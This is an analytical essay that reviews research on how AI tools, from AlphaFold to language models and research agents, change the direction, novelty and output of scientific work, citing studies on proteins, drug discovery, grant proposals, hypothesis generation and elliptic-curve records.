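AI projects tend to have more money. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) covers 58,746 projects that the US National Institutes of Health funded in the 2025 fiscal year. The 15.9% that involve AI received $675,129 on average, and the others received $595,135. A project with more money can pay for an unusual collaboration whether or not it uses AI. AI may also cause part of the funding difference, if AI projects ask for more because data and computing are expensive.

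Scientists who adopt AI may also be more capable than those who don't. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) cites a working paper by Zhengyi Yu on AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Yu found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely than others to adopt AlphaFold, and that adoption widened the gap in citations between more and less cited researchers. Adopters also work on different topics, since AI suits problems with plenty of data.

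Regression controls can remove differences that a database records, such as field and year, but not differences in ambition or talent. They can also remove differences that AI itself caused. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science: Returns, Reallocation, and Reorganization*, studied proposals to a large international funding agency, including those it rejected. They used keywords and a language model to identify which proposals involve AI and what it does in each, then linked this to budgets, teams and later publications. Proposals with AI had larger teams, covered a wider range of tasks and allocated more of their budgets to people. The improvement in scientific results was modest and concentrated among the most successful projects.

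These are associations, and the "reallocation" in the title refers to resources within projects. The main findings concern how scientists organise research and don't settle whether AI moves them towards new subjects or new combinations. They also reveal a problem with the studies of novelty, most of which control for the number of authors. If AI leads scientists to form larger teams, and larger teams make more unusual combinations up to a point, as Lee and colleagues found, then the control hides part of AI's effect, but omitting it attributes to AI whatever large teams would have done anyway.

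### What AlphaFold changed

Hill and Stein found a better test in the sudden arrival of AlphaFold2, the version that Google DeepMind unveiled in 2020.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, biologists have determined about 130,000 unique structures, which cover less than 0.1% of known proteins.

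AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares related sequences from many organisms to infer which amino acids lie close together in the folded protein. It can therefore make good predictions even for proteins that don't resemble any solved one. In a 2020 contest it scored nearly 90, and the judges treated 90 as equal to an experiment. Through 2016, the winners had rarely scored above 40. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released the code and the first 365,000 predicted structures for free, and a year later the collection covered more than 200 million proteins.

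AlphaFold's prediction added little for a protein whose structure was already solved, but it was often the first structural information available for an unsolved one. Hill and Stein used difference-in-differences to compare how research on the two groups changed after the release. Their sample is 546,646 proteins from SwissProt, a database in which expert curators link each protein to the papers that study it. Only 8% of these proteins had a solved structure. They counted papers from 2017 to 2024, excluding those that report structures, to measure AlphaFold's effect on other research.

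Solved proteins started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each as unsolved ones, so Hill and Stein compare proportional changes. They assume that, without AlphaFold, research on both groups would have grown or shrunk at the same rate. The two groups did follow similar trends from 2017 to 2020. Hill and Stein also avoid the main problem with studies of adopters, because they group proteins by what biologists knew about them before the release, regardless of who used the tool.

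### More research on unsolved proteins

The table gives the change in the average number of papers or tests per protein, calculated from the published coefficients. It compares the years from 2022 on with the years before.

| What is counted | Solved proteins | Unsolved proteins | Unsolved relative to solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, counted once for every protein they study | −39% | −29% | +16% |
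| Papers, divided among the proteins they study | −39% | −26% | +22% |
| Papers on a single protein | −38% | −23% | +25% |
| Tests of possible drugs | −44% | −43% | +2% (not significant) |

The counts fell for both groups, probably because curators need time to add recent papers. But research on unsolved proteins rose relative to research on solved ones, by 16% to 25% over the whole period and by 35% to 40% in 2024. Hill and Stein call this a "floodlight" effect, the opposite of the streetlight effect.

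A relative gain can overstate the amount of additional research. Suppose two groups of proteins would each have been the subject of 100 papers, but researchers shift eight of those papers from one group to the other. The counts become 108 and 92, a relative gain of 17% with no additional research. The result is therefore good evidence that AlphaFold changed the direction of research, but weaker evidence that it increased the total.

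Some other event around 2021 might have drawn attention to neglected proteins, so Hill and Stein checked which papers cite AlphaFold. By 2024 about 2% of all protein papers did, and the rate was about 50% higher for papers on unsolved proteins. The higher rate fits their explanation, but 2% is small. If AlphaFold raised research on unsolved proteins in 2024 by at least 35%, then at least a quarter of that year's papers on them exist because of AlphaFold, and nearly all of those don't cite it. Hill and Stein suggest that many researchers don't follow the request to cite the tool, which is plausible because biologists can look up its predictions on a website.

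Two further checks support a causal reading. When proteins also count as solved if biologists had solved a fairly similar one (at least 30% of the same sequence), the relative gain shrinks to between 7% and 17% but remains significant. The second check relies on a length cutoff, because Google DeepMind published no predictions for chains of fewer than 15 amino acids. Among short unsolved proteins, research on those just long enough to receive a prediction rose about 14-fold relative to the rest. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 2-fold to 200-fold in 2024, so only its direction is informative.

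### The experimenters carried on

Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept solving protein structures even after AlphaFold could predict them. Biologists added new structures to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, at about the same rate as before, and *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* published papers on them about as often. More than 60% of the structures added near the end of the study came from data collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories were starting new projects as well as finishing old ones.

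Part of the reason may be that experts prefer the work they trained for. AlphaFold's predictions also have limits. Hill and Stein cite a comparison by Terwilliger and co-authors, who found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully misplaced. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, whereas a biologist may want to know its shape when a drug is attached.

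Experimenters did use the predictions. The most common way to interpret X-ray data is to start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before the release, experimenters used this method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no solved relative than for those with one. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. Among structures solved with this method, over half of those without a solved relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with one.

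Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reach a less favorable conclusion about the same laboratories. For each of 530,495 proteins, they measured how much of its structure AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence, then compared well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins before and after the release. For proteins predicted entirely with high confidence, the rate of new structures rose by 41%, and the rate of follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the ones laboratories produced were closer to proteins they already knew. Structures showing a protein in a new shape or bound to another molecule became more common, while those from new protein families or with previously unseen folds became rarer.

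This is what Gans's theory predicts for AI that scientists use in their own research, which makes work in established areas easier. It doesn't contradict the floodlight effect, because the two studies look at different people. A cell biologist who only needs a rough structure can use the prediction and start work on an unfamiliar protein. A laboratory that solves structures gains less from being first to solve that protein, since a prediction already exists, and more from adding detail to a known one. Mohnen and Gans worry about the next generation of AI, which will learn from the structures that laboratories produce now. A structure from a remote family would be especially useful for training, but the laboratory that solves it gets little of that benefit.

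The two studies are harder to reconcile on experiments. Experiments on well-predicted proteins could rise 41% while the total stayed flat if laboratories moved away from poorly predicted ones. That shift should have raised the average confidence of AlphaFold's predictions for newly solved proteins, but Hill and Stein found that it fell by about one point on a scale of 100. They also cite a 2026 study by Qian in which structural biologists moved away from the best-predicted proteins. Well-predicted proteins tend to have many known relatives and a long history of research. Mohnen and Gans allow for separate trends in these characteristics after the release, and their result may depend on how well that adjustment works.

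Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, describes a study by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, in which researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted more structures than others. Their structures were also more likely to be unlike any known one. This could mean that AlphaFold leads scientists to study less familiar proteins, but it could also reflect who chooses to use it. Laboratories working on a protein with no solved relative have the most to gain from a prediction, so they would make up most of the users even if AlphaFold had not changed anyone's choice of protein.

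### Recombination or a change of subject

Suppose a biologist who has always measured where in the body certain well-known proteins are active now makes the same measurements on an obscure one. The subject is new, but the biologist cites the same journals and uses the same methods. If nobody knew anything about the protein, there was also hardly any existing knowledge of it to combine with other knowledge. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, this work adds to the stock of knowledge, and new combinations may come later.

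Other papers on neglected proteins do make new connections. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had shown that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, is essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognises sperm. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight*, the laboratory lacked the expertise to determine the structure it needed. AlphaFold supplied a structure for Tmem81, a protein whose structure was unsolved and that nobody had connected with reproduction. This led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and further experiments supported the idea. The resulting 2024 paper in *Cell* links proteins that earlier work had not, but a journal-based novelty indicator could easily miss this because everything in the paper belongs to molecular and reproductive biology.

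Hill and Stein count papers and do not measure novelty, so their results only hint at which kind of paper is more typical. The relative rise in research on unsolved proteins was a modest 16% for papers on what a protein does, which make up about half of the total. In 2024 it was between 60% and 100% for several smaller categories, including papers on disease and on interactions between proteins. One would expect to find new links in those two categories, but interaction papers are only 4% of the total, and papers on gene expression and protein sequences rose just as sharply.

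The table above suggests the opposite. The relative gain was 25% for papers on a single protein but 16% when each paper counts once for every protein it studies. If AlphaFold had mainly helped biologists connect proteins, the second figure should have been larger. Most of the extra work therefore seems to reflect a change in which proteins biologists study.

The same data would allow a proper test. About 43% of the papers that SwissProt links to a protein concern more than one protein, so researchers could count the pairs of proteins that appear together in a paper for the first time, as Wang and colleagues do with journals. They could then check whether new pairs that include a previously unsolved protein became more common after July 2021.

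### Tests of possible drugs

AlphaFold's supporters hoped above all that it would lead to new medicines. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and knowing the protein's structure helps chemists design a molecule that fits. Hill and Stein looked for early signs of this in ChEMBL, a public database of more than 24 million measurements of how small molecules act on proteins. After AlphaFold's release, tests on proteins whose structures had not previously been solved changed by about the same proportion as tests on proteins whose structures had.

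The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a relative fall of about 22% to a relative rise of about 34%, so the true effect could be a gain as large as the one in basic research. Drug companies also keep many results private. The data show no sign that drug research followed basic research to the newly illuminated proteins, but they don't rule it out.

Hill and Stein doubt that biologists had already solved the structures of all the proteins worth targeting. A US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. The more likely obstacle is that biologists cannot tell from a protein's structure whether it matters in a disease. They have to show that it does in cells and animals before a company will pay to test molecules, and the rise in basic research on these proteins may be the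 start of that work.

### Drugs of middling novelty

Lou and Wu (2021), in *AI on Drugs*, used patents and job advertisements to estimate each pharmaceutical firm's ability to develop and use AI. They compared this with the new pairs of drug and target that the firm took into preclinical studies, the stage before trials in people. Firms with more AI capability found more new pairs. The gain was larger for drugs of medium chemical novelty than for minor variations on existing drugs or entirely new ones. AI also helped more when scientists already knew the mechanism by which a drug would affect the disease, and less when the disease had no existing therapy.

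According to Lou and Wu, known mechanisms matter because they provide data to learn from and give experts a way to spot bad suggestions. The result for novelty may have a similar explanation, since chemists need little help with a minor variation and the AI has few examples to learn from for a drug unlike any other. Halicin is one exception. Researchers found this antibiotic by having a machine-learning system screen more than 100 million molecules, and its structure is quite different from those of earlier antibiotics.

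Employees with both AI skills and knowledge of drug discovery accounted for most of the effect, and those with AI skills alone contributed much less. This suggests that having both kinds of expertise in one person is part of what makes AI useful. But firms that recruit such people probably differ from their rivals in other ways, such as their budgets and the quality of their chemists, so the study has some of the same weaknesses as comparisons between scientists.

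The same is true of a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence, Alliances, and Innovation* (Lou and Rawley, 2026), which found that pharmaceutical firms with more AI resources shift their innovation towards alliances and develop more drugs with partners. This fits the prediction of Agrawal and colleagues' model that discovery tools increase the benefits of working with people who know different things. It would also happen if firms that are good at alliances were quicker to invest in AI.

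The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* describes a widely discussed November 2024 preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The preprint reported that an AI tool led researchers at a large company to find 44% more new materials. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT disowned the paper, saying it had no confidence in the data or the research, so its figures cannot be used as evidence.

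### Gene–disease pairs as combinations

*Finding Diamonds in the Rough* (Tranchero, 2023) comes closest to measuring how predictions affect recombination. The predictions come from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease and report the mutations that are more common among patients. Tranchero treats each gene-disease pair as a possible combination, about 7.2 million in all, and uses software to find the pairs that companies mention in their patent applications.

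The design is stronger than a comparison of firms. Researchers in these studies scan the whole genome instead of choosing genes in advance, so the results don't simply reflect where they expected to find something. Most of the researchers are academics, who publish their findings, so every company can read them at the same time. Between 2005 and 2019 they reported 17,965 new associations in the sample.

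After a study reported a pair, the average number of patent applications on it more than doubled. Predictions therefore lead companies to work on combinations they would otherwise have neglected. But about 84% of the reported pairs failed to reappear in later studies of the same disease, and more than a third of the patent applications went to these probable false leads. Those applications seldom led to highly cited patents or new drug molecules. Companies still chose far better than chance, since false leads made up a much smaller share of their applications than of the reported pairs.

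The companies that chose best had already published research on the gene, often in connection with a different disease. They pursued fewer predictions and focused on the good ones. Companies without that knowledge responded more strongly to the predictions and were more likely to pick false leads. A count of new gene–disease pairs would make the less knowledgeable companies look more innovative, although more of their combinations failed.

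Genome-wide association studies rely on statistical tests, not machine learning, and their high rate of false leads is part of why knowledge of genes was so valuable. Where AI predictions are more accurate, as AlphaFold's are, companies without such knowledge should make fewer mistakes, and the experts' advantage should shrink.

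## Whether findings on earlier machine learning hold for language models

Most of these novelty studies examine AI as a tool for analysing data, and they mostly cover years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The studies also detect AI use from what papers mention, so they can miss a team that asks a language model to suggest relevant papers or a research question.

### One system for search and discovery

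A language model can serve as both a search tool and a discovery tool in one conversation. It may find a paper in a field that the scientist doesn't follow, explain the jargon and suggest how to apply the result. Agrawal and colleagues' 2018 model implies that gains in search and discovery reinforce each other, but it doesn't show whether the additional combinations would join distant fields.

AlphaFold needed many solved protein structures to learn from, whereas a language model learns from text across fields and can suggest links between ideas for which no data set exists. But the model learns from what scientists have already written, which may pull its suggestions towards familiar ideas.

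Language models also change what novelty indicators measure. A biologist who uses a chatbot to search the literature has no need to cite computer science, so using AI no longer automatically raises journal-based scores. Text-based scores may now change even when the research doesn't, because a model that rewrites an abstract can add or remove unusual phrases.

So far, scientists seem to give language models only part of the work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists who were exploring often asked the AI what to investigate, but they usually supplied the specific research question themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. All three authors work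 for OpenAI, and scientists who join such a plan are probably keener on AI than most.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, studied a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. They found that scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions within a field.

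### More papers and less familiar references

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the originals and the rewritten versions. If a later abstract resembled the rewritten ones closely enough, they counted its authors as adopters from the month it was posted. This method detects help with writing, so a scientist who uses a language model only to find ideas counts as a non-adopter.

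Authors who adopted language models increased their output by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN relative to similar authors who had not. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89.3% on bioRxiv, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from easier writing in English. An author whose output rises from 10 papers to 15 produces more papers with new combinations unless the share of such papers falls by a third or more.

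These figures may overstate the effect. An author who posts several papers in a month has more chances of being flagged that month, so the recorded date of adoption may coincide with a busy period that AI did not cause. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't present their estimates as causal.

After adopting language models, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average. Those works also had slightly fewer citations, contrary to the worry that language models would lead everyone to cite the same famous papers.

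A better-designed study of what people read supports the same conclusion. In February 2023 Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers to compare readers who arrived from Bing with those who arrived from Google, before and after the change. Bing users' access to books rose by 26.3% relative to Google users', and they moved towards newer and less cited papers.

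Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that language models lead scientists to "a more diverse knowledge base". Their finding is good evidence of better search, but weak evidence of recombinatorial novelty. A biologist who cites a recent, obscure cell biology paper instead of a famous one from the same journal has not combined anything new. The journal-based indicators would also miss much of any real gain in novelty, because they leave out books, and Wang and colleagues' indicator ignores the least cited half of all journals.

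### Grant proposals closer to recent awards

Published papers leave out ideas that failed before publication. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential grant proposals from two large American research universities, including proposals that were not funded. About 1,600 went to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It also uses the public abstracts of 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards from 2021 to 2025.

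Qian and colleagues used a similar word-frequency method to estimate the share of machine-modified text in each abstract. They measured an abstract's distinctiveness as its average distance, in a text-embedding space, from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the abstracts within each year. They compared proposals by the same investigator, so lasting differences in talent or taste between investigators can't explain the results.

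Heavier use of language models was associated with lower distinctiveness in all four data sets. Awards at the 75th percentile of use ranked lower in distinctiveness than those at the 25th, by about 5 percentile points at the NSF and 4 at the NIH. At the NIH, the same difference in use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more publications, but not with significantly more highly cited ones. Qian and colleagues found no significant relationship between use and funding at the NSF.

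Qian and colleagues tested whether language models only make the prose more uniform by having a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 without altering their content. The average distinctiveness hardly changed, which makes it more likely that the ideas themselves became more conventional. It is still unclear whether language models caused this, because investigators may use them for safe proposals and write ambitious ones without them.

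The measure can also make a proposal that combines fields look less distinctive than one that stays within a single field. Suppose half of last year's grants are in one field and half in another, and the cosine distance between the two fields is 1. A proposal entirely within one field has an average distance of (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 from those grants. A proposal midway between the fields has a distance of 1 − cos 45°, or about 0.29, from each. The study is good evidence that proposals moved towards the centre of what agencies already fund, but some of those proposals may still contain new combinations.

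### Hypotheses that scientists rated

The most direct evidence on language models as a source of ideas comes from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They used a language model to extract the puzzle and the authors' own hypotheses from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then gave 26 language models the puzzle and its background, without the authors' answer, and asked for new hypotheses. Each preprint's authors received five of these and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. After quality checks, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained.

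Chat models that answer immediately converged on similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced hypotheses about as diverse as the human authors' own.

Another weakness of every model was that it rarely proposed null hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect. Authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and the models did so even less often, including research systems that could search the web. In 90.6% of the cases where authors proposed one, no model did. A null hypothesis can join two distant subjects as well as any other, so this gap concerns the kinds of claims that AI makes and doesn't show that it combines ideas less.

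Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more on its rated probability of being true than on its rated novelty. It rose by 0.31 points for each one-point rise in probability and by 0.12 points for each one-point rise in novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work, even though they rated these as less novel. Even if a model suggests a wide range of hypotheses, scientists could therefore choose conventional ones to pursue. The ratings may partly reflect attitudes to AI, since respondents knew where the hypotheses came from.

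### Seven metrics against the authors' ratings

Bao and colleagues also tested whether seven automatic measures of novelty could pick which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel. Across 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, each rated by a single scientist, all seven did about as well as guessing. Three of the measures compare a hypothesis with the text of the puzzle, by overall meaning or by shared sequences of two or three words. Others estimate how surprising its wording is or whether it follows logically from the puzzle, and the last is a system trained to evaluate research ideas.

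Scientists disagree about novelty too, so no measure could score 100%. In a separate set of conference submissions, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better about 61% of the time. But a language model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings chose correctly in 69% of biology pairs. The ratings therefore contain a pattern that the seven measures miss.

This result doesn't discredit the indicators behind the earlier studies. None of the seven is based on journal pairs, and all were used to distinguish between answers to the same puzzle, which are likely to be much more alike than two papers from the same field. Shibayama and colleagues compared whole papers and found that distance from earlier work was the best indicator of authors' opinions.

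Language models were also biased toward AI hypotheses when they judged novelty. DeepSeek-R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 6.67 and 4.36. Studies that use a language model to score the novelty of AI's ideas may therefore overstate how novel those ideas are. The survey doesn't show whether AI's hypotheses were more novel, because scientists rated only the AI ones.

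### How varied AI-generated research ideas are

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested systems that search the literature and revise their own proposals. They combined five designs with five language models, gave each system sets of five related papers and asked for a new research idea. The systems produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas.

The table gives average cosine distances between text embeddings. Breadth is the distance between ideas in the same area, and its human figure comes from the systems' starting papers. Distance from the start is the distance between an idea and its five starting papers, and its human figure comes from later papers that cite at least one of those five.

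| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth, all models | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Breadth, GPT-5.4 | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Distance from the start, all models | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Distance from the start, GPT-5.4 | 0.289 | 0.411 |

AI ideas were less spread out than human papers in all of the 12 broad fields except mathematics, and they stayed closer to their starting papers in all 12. Mixing ideas from different models raised breadth only slightly, to 0.570. One design, which told the AI to produce something "unlike anything seen before", moved ideas almost as far from the starting papers as human researchers went (0.382 against 0.410). But its ideas were also the most alike of any design, so they seem to have moved in similar directions.

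The comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage, because a human paper may cite one of the five starting papers only for a statistical method and then investigate something else, whereas the AI had to build on all five. The human papers also come from many teams with their own data and ways of writing, so a shared style among the AI's proposals could account for some of the 0.045 gap in breadth.

*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a small pilot in which one system generated a research direction for each of 24 researchers in three areas of AI. Four of the 24 were in groups that received repeated ideas. The sample is very small, but the system distinguished the researchers by their interests, which should have made repeats less likely.

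### Results that newer models have overtaken

Some of the evidence that AI ideas lack variety comes from models that scientists no longer have reason to use. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pools five data sets and finds that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less diverse than people's in all of them. The tasks included inventing unusual uses for objects and proposing environmentally friendly businesses. Since reasoning models produced ideas as diverse as scientists' ideas in the survey by Bao and colleagues, the result for GPT-4 is a poor guide to current models.

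The size of the effects that Kusumegi and colleagues found may also differ for newer models. Their data end in June 2024, before reasoning models and AI research assistants that search the web at length, and they expect later effects to be much larger. Current models write far better English than GPT-3.5 did, but it does not follow that they also lead scientists to more distant literature.

Tang and Yang's result is harder to dismiss as out of date, because the strongest of their five models, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest ideas. The other four were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. More capable models have since replaced GPT-5.4, and in Gans's theory, the effect can reverse once AI becomes capable enough. Nobody has yet repeated the test with the newer models.

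Scientists' preference for probable and familiar ideas doesn't depend on the model. Neither does the risk that many people who ask one system the same question will get the same answer.

### More hypotheses than tests

Codreanu and colleagues also surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. This is the testing bottleneck that Agrawal and colleagues' theory predicts.

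The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it relied on the scientists' own impressions. More hypotheses are not necessarily better ones. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not measure the hypotheses' quality, though he suspects many are worth considering.

Most respondents said AI gave them more insight from other disciplines, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Both can be true if AI gives scientists a wider range of ideas and they choose cautiously among them.

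Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year. Without AI it comes up with ten, three of which combine distant fields, and tests them all. With AI it comes up with 40, 12 of which combine distant fields. If it tests the ten most likely to be true, and distant combinations are usually less likely to be true, perhaps only one of the 12 is tested. The laboratory would have thought of four times as many distant combinations but published fewer. Novelty indicators count published papers, so they would show only the decline.

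A laboratory that prioritized unlikely ideas with large payoffs, as in Agrawal and colleagues' later model, would test more of the distant ideas. The ratings that Bao and colleagues collected suggest that scientists tend to do the opposite, most strongly in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive.

### A record in number theory

In mathematics, a computer can often check an idea immediately. In 2026, AI helped break a record for elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians study their rational solutions, in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. A rule combines any two solutions into another. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others with this rule, apart from a finite set. Curves of high rank are extremely rare.

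People set the previous record for the rank of an elliptic curve, 29, in 2024, an advance that had taken 18 years according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* (2026). Anthropic's Claude then found curves of rank 30 and 31. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* (2026), reports that Claude beat the old record in days. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026) credits a later curve, of rank at least 32, to Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li. Andrej Dujella's record page, *Rank ≥ 32*, lists that curve's 32 independent solutions, so anyone with suitable software can confirm the result.

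The AI-assisted searches built on Elkies's 2006 work, in which he found a curve of rank at least 28. Mathematicians had long searched within families that have one curve for each value of a number t, instead of testing unrelated curves. Each family forms an elliptic surface. On the surface that Elkies describes in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026), almost every curve has a rank of at least 17. Mathematicians then try values of t to find the few curves with many more independent solutions.

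The important combination here, of the geometry of surfaces with the search for individual curves, was decades old when AI took it up. The remaining task was to search a huge set of candidates with a clear goal and a test that took little computation, which Agrawal and colleagues' later model describes as choosing designs. The record is valuable, but it scores low on recombinatorial novelty, and a paper about it could cite the usual number theory journals. Claude arguably combined geometry, number theory and programming skills that few people have, which eases the burden of knowledge, but the mathematical ideas had already been combined. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, likewise presented the race as a sign of AI's current limits.

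Searching for record curves suits this kind of AI unusually well, so it is a poor guide to proofs that require linking two areas of mathematics. Elkies writes in his acknowledgements that he did most of the work on the surface in 2006 and used no AI, but that news of the AI-assisted records prompted him to write it up. No novelty indicator would detect this influence of AI on his paper. Other mathematicians can now combine his formulas with other results.
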